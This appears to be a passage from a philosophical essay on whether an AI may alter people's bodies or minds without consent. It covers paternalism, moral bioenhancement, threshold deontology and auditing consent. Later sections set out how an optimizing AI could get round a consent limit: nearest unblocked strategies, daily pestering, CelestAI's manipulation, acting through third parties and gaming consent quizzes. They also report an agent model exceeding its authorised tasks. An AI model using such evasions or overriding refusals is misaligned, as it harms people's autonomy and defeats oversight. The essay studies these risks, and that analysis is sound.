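Feinberg developed the exception into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes with a dangerous choice only if it isn't voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. A hard paternalist will also overrule a competent adult's informed and voluntary choice for that person's own good. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. A soft paternalist AI would first ask whether confusion or pressure from someone else explained Ada's refusal, while a hard paternalist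 AI would operate on her even if it was sure that she understood.

DeGrazia and Millum describe a dentist whose patient wants his wisdom teeth removed without an anaesthetic. The dentist may delay until she knows that he understands what this involves. Checking doesn't disrespect his judgment, because she doesn't yet have good reason to think the choice is autonomous. The patient loses little by waiting, but Ada might die while the AI checks. In the memory enhancement case, the mistake that nobody could undo was going ahead, but here waiting may be one too. If the AI has serious doubts about whether Ada's refusal is voluntary and no time to resolve them, a soft paternalist would let it operate. It would be better to give her a drug that lowers her blood pressure for a day, if that would work. This would still modify her without consent, but she could make the decision about the operation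 herself afterwards.

Feinberg also thought that the greater and less reversible the danger, the more clearly voluntary a choice must be. This rule is sensible for human doctors, but it would let an AI override almost any fatal refusal, because such a refusal would have to meet the highest standard and an AI could find fault with almost anyone's reasoning. A designer could close this loophole by fixing the test of voluntariness in advance, limiting how often the AI may repeat it, and treating a passing result as final for that procedure.

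Another temptation is to manipulate Ada into agreeing. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy because of the side effects. The hospital sends in a young doctor who reminds him of the daughter he never had. She laughs at his jokes and scolds him gently, and he agrees. DeGrazia and Millum regard his consent as valid, and think the manipulation justified if the benefit was large enough and no less objectionable method would have worked. They stress that such cases should be rare. Such cases probably would be rare with human staff, but an AI might find an approach like this for nearly every patient, so a designer has reason to rule out this kind of manipulation.

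Many legal systems take the soft paternalist view and let competent adults refuse life-saving treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. Hard paternalists think this sacrifices too much, because death ends a person's ability to choose. But an AI that could override every fatal refusal would take the final decision away from Ada in the cases where she might care most about making it.

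### Compulsory moral enhancement

Mill's principle doesn't protect a refusal that endangers other people. For example, DeGrazia and Millum think a hospital may require a patient with infectious tuberculosis to accept isolation. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu go much further, arguing that the danger people pose to one another may justify changing everybody's motives.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that people can now wipe out life on Earth, that harming is easier than benefiting, and that traditional moral education probably won't be enough to prevent catastrophe. They therefore favour moral bioenhancement, the use of biological methods, such as drugs that increase sympathy, to make people behave more morally. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their earlier view that safe enhancements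 should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water". The people who most need these enhancements are the least inclined to take them, so a voluntary programme might improve many people who are already kind but miss someone who is building a weapon.

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend the God Machine, an imagined computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, rape or torture, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It leaves petty theft alone, because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse. They don't expect anyone to build the machine soon, if ever.

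The philosopher John Harris, Persson and Savulescu's main critic, calls their God Machine horrific and compares living under it to selling oneself into slavery. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything can be a moral enhancement if it denies people the chance to choose to try to be good. Persson and Savulescu reply that the machine would leave nearly all freedom intact, and that the freedom to torture a child is worth very little compared with the harm to the child. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) offers a reading of Harris's objection that may withstand the God Machine example, but he thinks it still needs an explanation of why the freedom to do wrong outweighs the value of people acting rightly.

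Vojin Rakić wants moral enhancement to remain voluntary. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, he thinks compulsion would deprive people of an essential part of human existence and would itself be a form of "ultimate harm". In this debate, the term means a catastrophe that destroys humanity or makes life not worth living. Calling compulsion ultimate harm is an exaggeration if people lose only the ability to commit atrocities, but it is more plausible if a drug reshapes everyone's motives.

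In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow (2013) doubts that altering people's feelings makes them better people. He points out that a sedative gas can stop an assault without morally enhancing the attacker. He may be right that this isn't moral enhancement, but the victim would still want the gas used.

If consent is a limit, the most important objection to universal enhancement is that it changes so many people who pose no danger. If one person in ten million would otherwise cause a catastrophe, there are about 800 such people in a world of eight billion, and a universal programme modifies ten million people for each of them. The God Machine would modify far fewer people, because it acts only on those who are about to decide to cause a catastrophe, but it would have to read everyone's mind to find them.

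### Enhancing people without telling them

People can evade a compulsory programme if they know about it. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be secret. He assumes that the enhancement is safe and effective, and that nothing else would prevent ultimate harm. In one of his examples, doctors give children the enhancement along with their vaccinations without telling the children or their parents.

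He compares an open programme with a secret one by the values that public health officials normally consider:

- *Utility.* Fewer people escape a secret programme, so it is more likely to prevent the catastrophe. Nobody suffers from knowing that the state has overridden their wishes.
- *Liberty.* An open programme needs fines, isolation or prison for people who refuse, and a secret one doesn't.
- *Equality and fairness.* Rich people can't buy their way out of a programme they have never heard of.
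- *Authenticity.* People embrace their new motives more easily as their own if they don't know that someone else put them there.

Crutchfield concedes that an open programme is more transparent and may be better for trust and solidarity. He also admits that, by the same argument, someone who finds secret enhancement unacceptable should reject compulsory enhancement too. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he defends both secrecy and compulsion outright.

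Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, replies that secrecy only reduces the risk of catastrophe, and nobody knows by how much. He compares covert moral bioenhancement to a secret Covid-19 programme that disguises the vaccine as a flu jab. About 3% of people in the United Kingdom refused vaccination in summer 2021, and he thinks reaching them wouldn't have justified the deception. If people discovered that the authorities had secretly altered their values, they might riot or stop trusting other public programmes. He also argues that not knowing about a restriction doesn't make anyone freer.

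The comparison with Covid understates Crutchfield's case in one respect. People who refused the vaccine were probably not much more infectious than other unvaccinated people, but those who refuse moral enhancement may include most of the people it is meant to stop. Enhancing the last 3% of people could therefore remove much more than 3% of the danger. But an open programme reveals who has refused, so the authorities could watch those people instead of altering them.

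Alexander Zambrano, another critic, argues that people who know about an enhancement can decide whether to embrace or reject the motives it gives them. Crutchfield's reply, *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019), disputes the claim that secrecy damages autonomy more than openness does. Austin-Eames doubts that people could simply reject deeply held values, even if they knew where those values came from. He relies instead on the simpler point that people can dissent from an enhancement only if they know about it.

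Crutchfield's secret enhancement programme needs no penalties because nobody gets the chance to refuse. An AI that may act unless someone objects could carry out the same programme without meeting an objection. If the AI needs actual consent, every secret enhancement violates that limit, even if nobody complains.

### Prison without consent, treatment without consent

Douglas, who defends a right against mental interference, has also argued for forcing some treatments on criminals. Some jurisdictions require sex offenders to take testosterone-lowering drugs, often as a condition of parole. Critics say that a prisoner can't freely consent when the alternative is more prison. In *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, Douglas (2014) asks why the state needs the prisoner's consent.

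Douglas starts from what he calls minimal incarceration, which severely restricts people's movements and contacts but exposes them to no more danger than they would face outside. Most people think the state may impose this on some offenders without consent. It may not impose it on innocent people, so committing a crime must weaken the right to move and associate freely. Douglas asks why the crime doesn't also weaken the right to refuse an injection.

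One answer is that the right to bodily integrity is harder to lose. Douglas tests this by imagining two people infected with a new strain of Ebola. The only way to stop Jill from spreading it is three months of quarantine, and the only way to stop Jane is an injection that won't cure her. Both refuse. If the right to bodily integrity were harder to lose, injecting Jane should take a greater threat to justify than confining Jill, but Douglas doesn't think it clearly does. His intuition is that the threshold for quarantine should be at least as high as for the injection.

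Douglas also considers whether injecting someone with a drug does more harm than imprisoning them or shows more contempt for their agency. Prison can wreck relationships and careers, while many drugs have only minor side effects. Prison is also imposed regardless of what the prisoner wants. Douglas limits the argument to injected drugs, and he doesn't claim to have refuted the requirement for consent.

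Elizabeth Shaw objects that epidemics are emergencies and most decisions about offenders are not. She gives the example of Joe, who sometimes loses consciousness at the wheel. The authorities could ban him from driving, which would isolate him, or forcibly inject him with a drug that keeps him conscious while he drives. Shaw thinks the ban is better. She also cites a study in which psychiatric inpatients tended to prefer seclusion or restraint to compulsory treatment. In *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, Douglas (2016) agrees about Joe, but doubts that a driving ban violates the right to free movement as prison would. Gulzaar Barn, in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?*, notes that Douglas assumes minimal incarceration is justified without arguing for it. A reader persuaded that prison and forced injections are either both justified or both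 unjustified could therefore reject both.

Another possible reply is that these drugs change what a person wants, while a locked door does not. Douglas's 2014 argument concerns only interference with the body, so the right against mental interference that he later defended may provide the distinction he was looking for.

Even if Douglas is right, his argument doesn't permit an AI to modify people for crimes it predicts. Offenders become liable to treatment through something they have done, and Ada has done nothing. But in the exchange with Shaw, Douglas thinks that when either quarantine or treatment would remove a danger, it is generally better to let the person choose between them than to impose one. This suggests that an AI entitled to confine someone could offer modification as an alternative. The confinement must be justified on its own, because otherwise the AI would be using it as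 a threat to get consent.

### Where courts have drawn the line

Courts have had to decide similar questions, and they have mostly been more willing to penalise a refusal than to permit force.

In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to two, a law under which the city of Cambridge had ordered residents to get vaccinated against smallpox. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said an earlier vaccination had made him ill, refused and was fined $5. The Court allowed a penalty for refusing, and nobody vaccinated Jacobson by force.

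*Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021) has the same structure. Czech law required childhood vaccination against a list of diseases. The authorities fined a father who hadn't had his children fully vaccinated, and nurseries turned away other unvaccinated children. The European Court of Human Rights held, by sixteen votes to one, that these measures didn't violate the right to respect for private life. It noted in its judgment that the law didn't allow anyone to vaccinate the children by force.

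In *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), Robert McFall asked a Pennsylvania court to compel his cousin David Shimp to donate bone marrow. McFall had a fatal bone marrow disease, and Shimp was the only suitable donor he had found. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the procedure or allow a penalty for refusing. McFall died about two weeks later.

Charles Sell, a dentist charged with fraud, was too delusional to stand trial, and the government wanted to give him antipsychotic drugs against his will. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the government may do this to make a defendant fit for trial, but only if an important government interest is at stake, the drugs are likely to work without making the trial unfair, less intrusive methods are unlikely to achieve the same result, and the treatment is medically appropriate. The Court threw out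 the order to medicate Sell because the lower courts hadn't properly considered these conditions.

Jacobson was unvaccinated and might infect his neighbours, so he was part of the danger. Shimp, however, didn't cause his cousin's disease and was only a possible means of curing it. An AI's designer could therefore set a much higher threshold for modifying someone whose body would be useful to others than for modifying someone who is about to harm them.

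The line between penalties and force is less secure than these four cases suggest. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court relied on *Jacobson* to allow Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck against her will. It said the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". A penalty can also be so severe that it leaves people no real choice. Jacobson could pay a $5 fine, but few people could refuse an AI that would cut off their food if they did.

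### Threshold deontology

Threshold deontology is the view that a constraint holds against ordinary benefits but gives way once enough harm is at stake. Nozick left this possibility open in a footnote on "catastrophic moral horror", saying he hoped largely to avoid the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the hard questions about rights that he fails to address.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended a threshold in a 1989 article on torture. He thinks it is wrong to torture one innocent person to save two others from torture. But he doesn't think one should let a terrorist's nuclear bomb destroy a city to avoid torturing one innocent person. Most people share both judgments, and a threshold accommodates both.

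Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objects that the threshold is arbitrary. He would ask why a thousand lives are enough if nine hundred are not. Moore's reply, *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), summarises the objection as the claim that deontologists add thresholds only to escape devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports thresholds.

Moore has compared the puzzle to asking how many stones make a heap. We can be sure that two stones aren't a heap and that ten thousand are, without knowing where the change happens. This answers the claim that no threshold exists, but a programmer still has to choose a number. Legislators do the same when they set a speed limit of 50 instead of 49, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice even though there is a reason to have a limit.

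Alexander also objects that a threshold produces odd results in cases close to it. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 deaths, and 999 people will die unless the AI modifies a refuser. The AI may not modify him. If one more person enters the danger zone, it may, and all 1,000 survive. So both the AI and the 999 people would have a reason to bring another person into danger.

A designer can forbid the AI to count any danger that it created or encouraged. This removes the AI's incentive to create or encourage danger, but the 999 still have theirs. Their friend would be taking a real risk, which would deter some people, but the designer can't eliminate the problem without removing the threshold.

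The designer could also soften the jump by making the threshold depend on the modification. Overriding a refusal might require 100 deaths at stake for a sedative that wears off in an hour, and 100,000 for a permanent change of personality. The refusal would still be a constraint, not a weight. Having more thresholds would create more places for odd results, but each jump would matter less.

### A refuser who might release a pathogen

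Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refuser has a 1% chance of releasing a pathogen that would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000, and the designer has set the threshold for overriding a refusal at 1,000. The AI could remove the danger by altering his motives. It might instead be able to protect everyone else with air filters, vaccines for people who want them and tighter control of laboratory supplies.

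| Best alternative to modifying him | Chance of release | Expected deaths | Modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1% | 10,000 | Allowed |
| Partial shielding | 0.2% | 2,000 | Allowed |
| Full shielding | 0.01% | 100 | Forbidden |

The man is equally dangerous in every row, and only the alternatives differ. The threshold should therefore apply to the number of additional deaths that modifying him would prevent compared with the best alternative. If the AI compared modification only with doing nothing, it could credit the modification with saving 10,000 lives even when filters would save 9,900 of them. *Sell* similarly requires that less intrusive methods be unlikely to work.

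Full shielding still leads to a hundred deaths on average, which a defender of the limit has to accept. Without any shielding, the AI may modify the man even though about 99 out of a hundred people like him would never have released anything.

Tiny chances of enormous disasters can also meet a threshold for expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so the AI could modify someone because of a very remote possibility. Crutchfield's argument makes this problem worse because he treats ultimate harm as indefinitely bad, so any chance of it would pass any threshold. A designer could add a minimum probability, such as one in a thousand. The AI would then have to rely on shielding against less likely disasters, however large.

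Dangers that many people create together are harder to handle. If a thousand refusers each add 999 expected deaths, none of them reaches the threshold, and the limit protects them all while 999,000 people are expected to die. If the AI adds their risks together, it may modify people who each contribute very little. Epidemics often raise this problem because one unvaccinated person seldom makes much difference. Modest penalties fit such cases better than force, because they can persuade enough people to change their minds without modifying anyone against their will.

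### Whether a more capable AI has fewer conflicts

The pathogen example suggests that an AI will need to override fewer people as it becomes more capable. A weak system might only be able to modify the refuser or do nothing. A stronger one could design the filters, produce a vaccine in a week, or work out what he is angry about and help him with it. The same is true of some people who endanger only themselves. If a patient refuses a transfusion for religious reasons but accepts surgery, an AI that can operate without donated blood could save his life without overriding his refusal.

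But greater capability can also create conflicts. An AI that predicts better will detect dangers that nobody saw before. The people who refuse may also have powerful tools of their own, and if Persson and Savulescu are right that harming is easier than benefiting, defenses may not keep up with weapons.

The AI may also influence which alternatives exist. If it works on changing motives and neglects filters, changing motives will be the only option it has in an emergency. A designer should therefore require it to develop shields in advance, even when they cost more than modification. Some shields are oppressive. The AI could protect everyone from the refuser by locking him up for life or by watching every laboratory worker all day, and a consent limit that covers only body and mind would allow both. Other limits have to protect liberty and privacy, and someone may prefer a brief treatment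 to lifelong confinement.

Some conflicts would remain no matter how capable the AI became. Ada might object to any change in her brain, so no new technique would satisfy her. If her death is the only harm at stake and her refusal is voluntary, a soft paternalist lets her die. If the harm is to others and shielding has failed, an absolutist accepts the 10,000 expected deaths, while a threshold deontologist modifies the refuser.

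A threshold deontologist can admit that overriding a refusal wrongs the person who refused, even when it prevents serious harm. DeGrazia and Millum think rights are very important, but that other moral considerations can outweigh the wrong of violating one. If the AI does override a refusal, it should choose the smallest change that removes the danger, prefer a temporary one, and tell the person what it did. If the person was ill or mistaken and not malicious, they also have a good claim to compensation.

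### Who sets the threshold and who checks the forecast

Harris asks who would regulate or review the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could decide which borderline acts the machine should prevent. Some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people, would always be forbidden. If the assembly were about to permit one, the machine would intervene in its decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes.

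Their arrangement would stop a legislature from legalising murder, but it also lets the AI alter the minds of its reviewers. If the AI misread a proposal to correct one of its errors as an attempt to legalise killing, it could prevent the correction, and nobody would remember why the proposal had failed. A designer who wants some rules to be permanent can make them hard to change without giving the AI access to legislators' minds.

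The choice of threshold is a moral judgment about how many deaths justify overriding one person's refusal. A legislature has a better claim than a company to make it, because the people who might be modified can vote and object. It should publish the number before any case arises, so that nobody can adjust it to target a particular person. Publication would help blackmailers, but if the threshold were secret, citizens couldn't tell whether the AI had followed it.

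Once a legislature has fixed the threshold, each case depends on the AI's forecast. If the refuser's true chance of releasing the pathogen is 0.05% rather than 1%, the expected deaths fall from 10,000 to 500, and the AI may not override his refusal. The estimate is difficult to check. Among 300 similar people, we would expect about three releases if the chance were 1% and probably none if it were 0.05%, but nobody would let 300 people go ahead to find out. Reviewers would have to examine the evidence about this man, check how well the AI forecasts more common events, and get an estimate from a system that doesn't share its data or training.

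They should also check the claim that shielding won't work, because a false claim about shielding can justify a modification as easily as an exaggerated danger can. In *Sell*, the government had to persuade a judge that force was necessary. The AI should also have to persuade someone else, and the refuser or a representative should be able to answer its argument. Nobody could do this in Crutchfield's secret programme, because the people affected would never learn about the forecast.

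Review takes time, and the AI might say that the release is an hour away. The designer has to decide in advance what the AI should do if the reviewers don't answer. The AI could shield people and confine the refuser while it waits, since a court can free him if the forecast turns out to be wrong. If neither would work in time, the designer must either let the AI modify him based on its own forecast or accept that an emergency may kill people the AI could have saved.

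## Testing whether the limit holds against a capable optimizer

Under the hybrid design, the AI still rates a future where Ada has the memory enhancement above one where she doesn't. The consent limit blocks one way of reaching that future. A capable AI will look for others, and some would satisfy the wording of the limit while making Ada's refusal ineffective.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

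If programmers forbid an AI's highest-scoring plan but leave its goal unchanged, it often chooses the most similar plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. Arbital calls this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. It arises because whatever made the first plan score well probably makes similar plans score well too.

In Arbital's example, programmers build an AI to make people happy and catch it planning to give them heroin. They add a large penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it starts researching a new one. They forbid it to drug people by force, and it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it. When they rule that out too, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily, which no longer breaks a consent rule.

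The argument depends on three conditions. The AI must choose its actions by searching for ones that achieve its goal. The possible actions must be too varied for anyone to list all those similar to a forbidden one. Noughts and crosses fails this condition, because a programmer who bans the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Finally, the AI must lack a complete account of what people value, since an AI that had one wouldn't need the prohibitions.

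The argument might not apply to an AI that pursues extrapolated preferences, because such an AI might not meet the last condition. If its target captured everything people care about, including how they feel about being worn down, it would have no reason to wear Ada down. But then it would hardly need a consent limit. The limit changes what the AI does only when it forbids something that would advance the target, and in those cases the AI has a reason to get around it.

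One commenter on the Arbital article thought that any system built to maximise something, with ad hoc penalties to exclude bad solutions, was doomed, and he expected reasonable people not to build one. The hybrid design has some of this structure. Gaps in the wording of its consent limit are no harder to find even if, as its defenders can argue, consent is a principle rather than an ad hoc patch.

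### Putting the refusal into the target

In an example with invented numbers, the enhancement is worth 10, and a searchable diary, which Ada would accept, is worth 4. If the AI explains the procedure once, she has a 30% chance of agreeing and otherwise gets the diary, so this plan is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. If the AI raises the subject every day, in whatever way works best on her, she has a 90% chance of agreeing, so this plan is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, or 8.9 after subtracting 0.5 for the annoyance. Both plans wait for her yes, so a limit that only checks for a yes permits both, and the AI chooses to pester her because that plan is worth more.

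The designer could instead change the target to give weight to refusals, but the result depends on how the target does so. If the enhancement counts only when Ada accepts it, the AI still pesters her, because pestering produces acceptance. If the target also subtracts something for every refusal, the AI has even more reason to get rid of refusals.

Suppose instead that once Ada has refused the enhancement, it counts for nothing, whatever she says later. The AI then gains nothing by pestering her, so it builds the diary. But it also has no reason to explain the procedure, or to provide the enhancement if she changes her mind on her own. A less strict target might count the enhancement if she would have changed her mind without the AI's involvement, but it still wouldn't count it if she changed her mind because of the AI's honest explanation.

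A designer can combine a target of this kind with a consent limit. The target removes much of the motive to get around the limit, and the limit still protects Ada if the designer made a mistake in the target.

### A story about an AI that needs consent

*Friendship Is Optimal*, a fan fiction story from late 2012 by Iceman, follows an AI under a consent rule. The story isn't evidence of how real systems behave, but it describes the main ways around a refusal in unusual detail. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, a programmer named Hanna builds the AI, CelestAI, to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Its goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It can do this best by uploading people into the game, which destroys their bodies. It may not upload people without their consent or coerce them into giving it. By the end, nearly everyone on Earth has consented.

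CelestAI changes some people's minds by finding out what makes them unhappy. It persuades a lonely man named David to upload by dwelling on his failures in dating. Another character, Lars, is miserable for his first month in the game, then learns that CelestAI could alter his brain to make him enjoy being a pony. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would decide he wanted this. It stares at him until he realises that it has done so. An AI could treat Ada the same way by letting her struggle with her sources until she asked for help.

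Life also gets worse for those who refuse, although CelestAI never punishes them. As people leave for the game, nobody remains to do essential jobs, and Lars finds that his money buys less and less. Ada might similarly find that all her friends had accepted the enhancement and that every interesting job now required it.

An optimizer can act through other people. Lars dislikes the deal that allows uploading, but he accepts it because it will make him rich and he can take credit for the idea. In Ada's case, the AI might recruit her brother or her employer, or pay a surgeon whom the limit doesn't bind. A side constraint is especially vulnerable to this because it restricts only what the AI itself does. The designer should count any modification that the AI pays for, arranges or encourages as the AI's own.

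The remaining way around the limit is a loose definition of "consent". CelestAI only needs people to say the right words, even if they are drunk or don't understand them. Lars gets drunk on a single virtual beer, and TV Tropes suggests that CelestAI injected alcohol into his blood to make him easier to manipulate. The usual conditions for valid consent would rule this out, but an AI can exploit a better definition too. If Ada must pass a quiz to show that she understands the procedure, the AI can teach her the answers without helping her understand it.

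One man never agrees to be uploaded. CelestAI leaves him alone until he dies, then turns the Earth into material for its computers. It has never uploaded anyone without consent as it defines the term, so a judge who only counted violations would find nothing wrong.

Iceman later argued in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) that real AI is unlike this. He points out that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, don't produce plans and pick the highest-scoring one, and that GPT-4 gave pretty good answers about what people want. An AI system that doesn't search for ways to reach a goal won't search for ways around a limit either.

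This was a fair point about the models he described, but developers now also train agents to complete long tasks, and such an agent may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned release of the model after it tended, in internal tests, to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions.

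### Eight targets for a person who can change

CelestAI can satisfy Lars either by giving him what he wants or by changing what he wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this choice. In its model, a person's cognitive state includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The AI's actions can change this state, so two versions of the same person may score the same action differently.

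In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently scores being shown them at −100, but after the change he would score it at 100. If the AI judges each step by Bob's preferences at that step, showing him conspiracy theories three times in a row scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The AI therefore changes him, even though he didn't want to be changed. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences. If the AI can keep the changed person better satisfied on average than the unchanged one, then over a long enough period its best plan is to change the person.

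They count an AI as influencing someone if the person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the AI did nothing. They then compare eight targets:

| Target | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Permits any influence that the changed person approves of |
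| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences, and may still change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and may still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits little except inaction |
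| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still permits quick influence, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the AI could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues list CEV as a privileged reward. They use the example of Derek to show how pursuing such a reward can lead people to reject it. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and then he hates being one. Likewise, an AI that gave Ada what her extrapolated self wanted might turn her into someone who rejected it.

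ParetoUD is the most protective of the eight. It allows a plan only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. It then excludes any allowed plan if another is better for one version and no worse for the rest. This would stop the AI from pestering Ada, but it might also stop it from explaining the procedure. Suppose the Ada who refuses scores the enhancement at −5, and an honest explanation has a 30% chance of leading her to accept it. By her present preferences, the explanation is worth 0.3 × −5 = −1.5, which is worse than the AI doing nothing, so ParetoUD forbids it unless she values the explanation for its own sake.

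Most people would find this absurd, because they don't mind being persuaded by good reasons. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can only indirectly express people's views about being influenced. They also observe that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. For example, the person might be a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. A rule based only on the numbers can't allow the lessons and forbid the conspiracy theories.

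Choosing between a wide and a narrow coverage rule raises the same difficulty for the hybrid design, though that design isn't one of the eight. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how preferences should change.

More recently, Kanwal and Tran (2026) built on this work in *Constructive Alignment*. They want developers to govern how AI shapes people's preferences over time instead of just satisfying the preferences people have. They think preferences should develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, safe from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and that leave people more empowered. These aims are sensible, but a designer still needs a way to tell whether an AI meets them.

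### How persuasive AI already is

An AI doesn't need CelestAI's powers to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The control group chatted about something non-political. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000, raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to the control group. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

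In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

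Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading would do little to protect Ada, because a lasting enhancement needs her agreement only on the day of the procedure and, unlike a new opinion about a policy, would remain if she later changed her mind.

The experiments don't show how many people an AI could persuade to have a brain procedure, because the participants were volunteers in online surveys and agreeing with a policy had no consequences for them. But the results suggest two precautions. The AI could be required to wait several months after a person agrees, without any further persuasion, and then ask again. It could also be required to write at human length and speed when it seeks consent, although people felt they learned less from the slower AI.

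### Whether refusing costs anything

A judge checking whether the AI is pressuring people can start with those who refuse. If refusal is a real option, it should leave them no worse off than if the AI had never made the offer. The judge could track their rents, wages and medical care, and compare them with those of similar people in towns where the AI has offered nothing. If refusers in Ada's town wait nine days for a doctor and similar people elsewhere wait four, the judge should find out why.

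This check can expose threats and penalties, but it won't detect flattery, lies or conditioning, which leave refusers no poorer. It can also raise false alarms. If Ada's neighbours freely accept the enhancement and then win every job she applies for, she is worse off, but the AI may have treated her well. So the judge should also check whether the AI gives refusers the same prices and services as everyone else.

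Equal treatment wouldn't have been enough in Iceman's story, where the AI's success predictably emptied the world. A designer who wants to prevent this could make the AI protect what refusers already have, for instance by replacing their lost wages. This would be expensive if many people refused. And if the AI had been running the town's economy for years, it would be hard to say what refusers would have had without it.

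### Where refusals fall

The judge can also compare refusal rates in places where the AI operates with those in comparable places where it doesn't. Suppose, with invented rates, that 40% of people in both groups refuse the enhancement at first. A few years later, 5% refuse where the AI operates and 36% refuse where it doesn't. The rate has fallen by 35 points in the first group and 4 in the second, so the AI's presence seems to account for about 31 points of the drop.

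The comparison works only if the towns would have changed in similar ways without the AI. Choosing at random which towns get the AI would help. The judge should also track individuals, because the refusal rate can fall without anyone changing their mind. If 3,700 of the town's 4,000 refusers moved away, the rate would drop to about 5%, or 300 of the remaining 6,300 people. And if the AI's arguments reached the comparison towns through the news or relatives, the 31 points would understate its influence.

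A drop of this size is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove manipulation. The AI may have explained the procedure well, or made it safer in response to people's objections. To test this, human doctors in a third group of towns could offer the same improved procedure and give people the same facts. If refusals there fell to 10%, the facts and the improvements would explain most of the drop. If they fell only to 33%, something else about the AI would explain most of it. That could be pressure, or it could be patience, since an AI can answer questions for much longer than a doctor can.

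A steady refusal rate wouldn't show that the AI respects consent either. The AI might pressure only the few people whose refusals mattered most, such as the legislators who set its threshold for overriding consent. It might also recognise the trial and behave well until the trial ended.

### Asking people away from the AI

An independent interviewer could then talk to people who have switched from no to yes, before the AI modifies them. The interviewer would show each person a record of what the AI said and did to get their agreement, and ask whether they still wanted to go ahead. If 900 out of 1,000 did, that would be good evidence that the AI hadn't simply worn them down. If only 400 did, most of the agreements would have depended on people not knowing how the AI got them.

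The interviews need to happen before the procedure, because the enhancement might change how people judge it. Bob the conspiracy theorist would also endorse what the AI had done to him. But even early interviews can be misleading. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, and that they judge the same medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate instead of its death rate. Some people would therefore stand by consent that the AI had manipulated them into giving, and the interviewer's wording could sway others. Different interviewers could word the question differently to see how much the answers changed.

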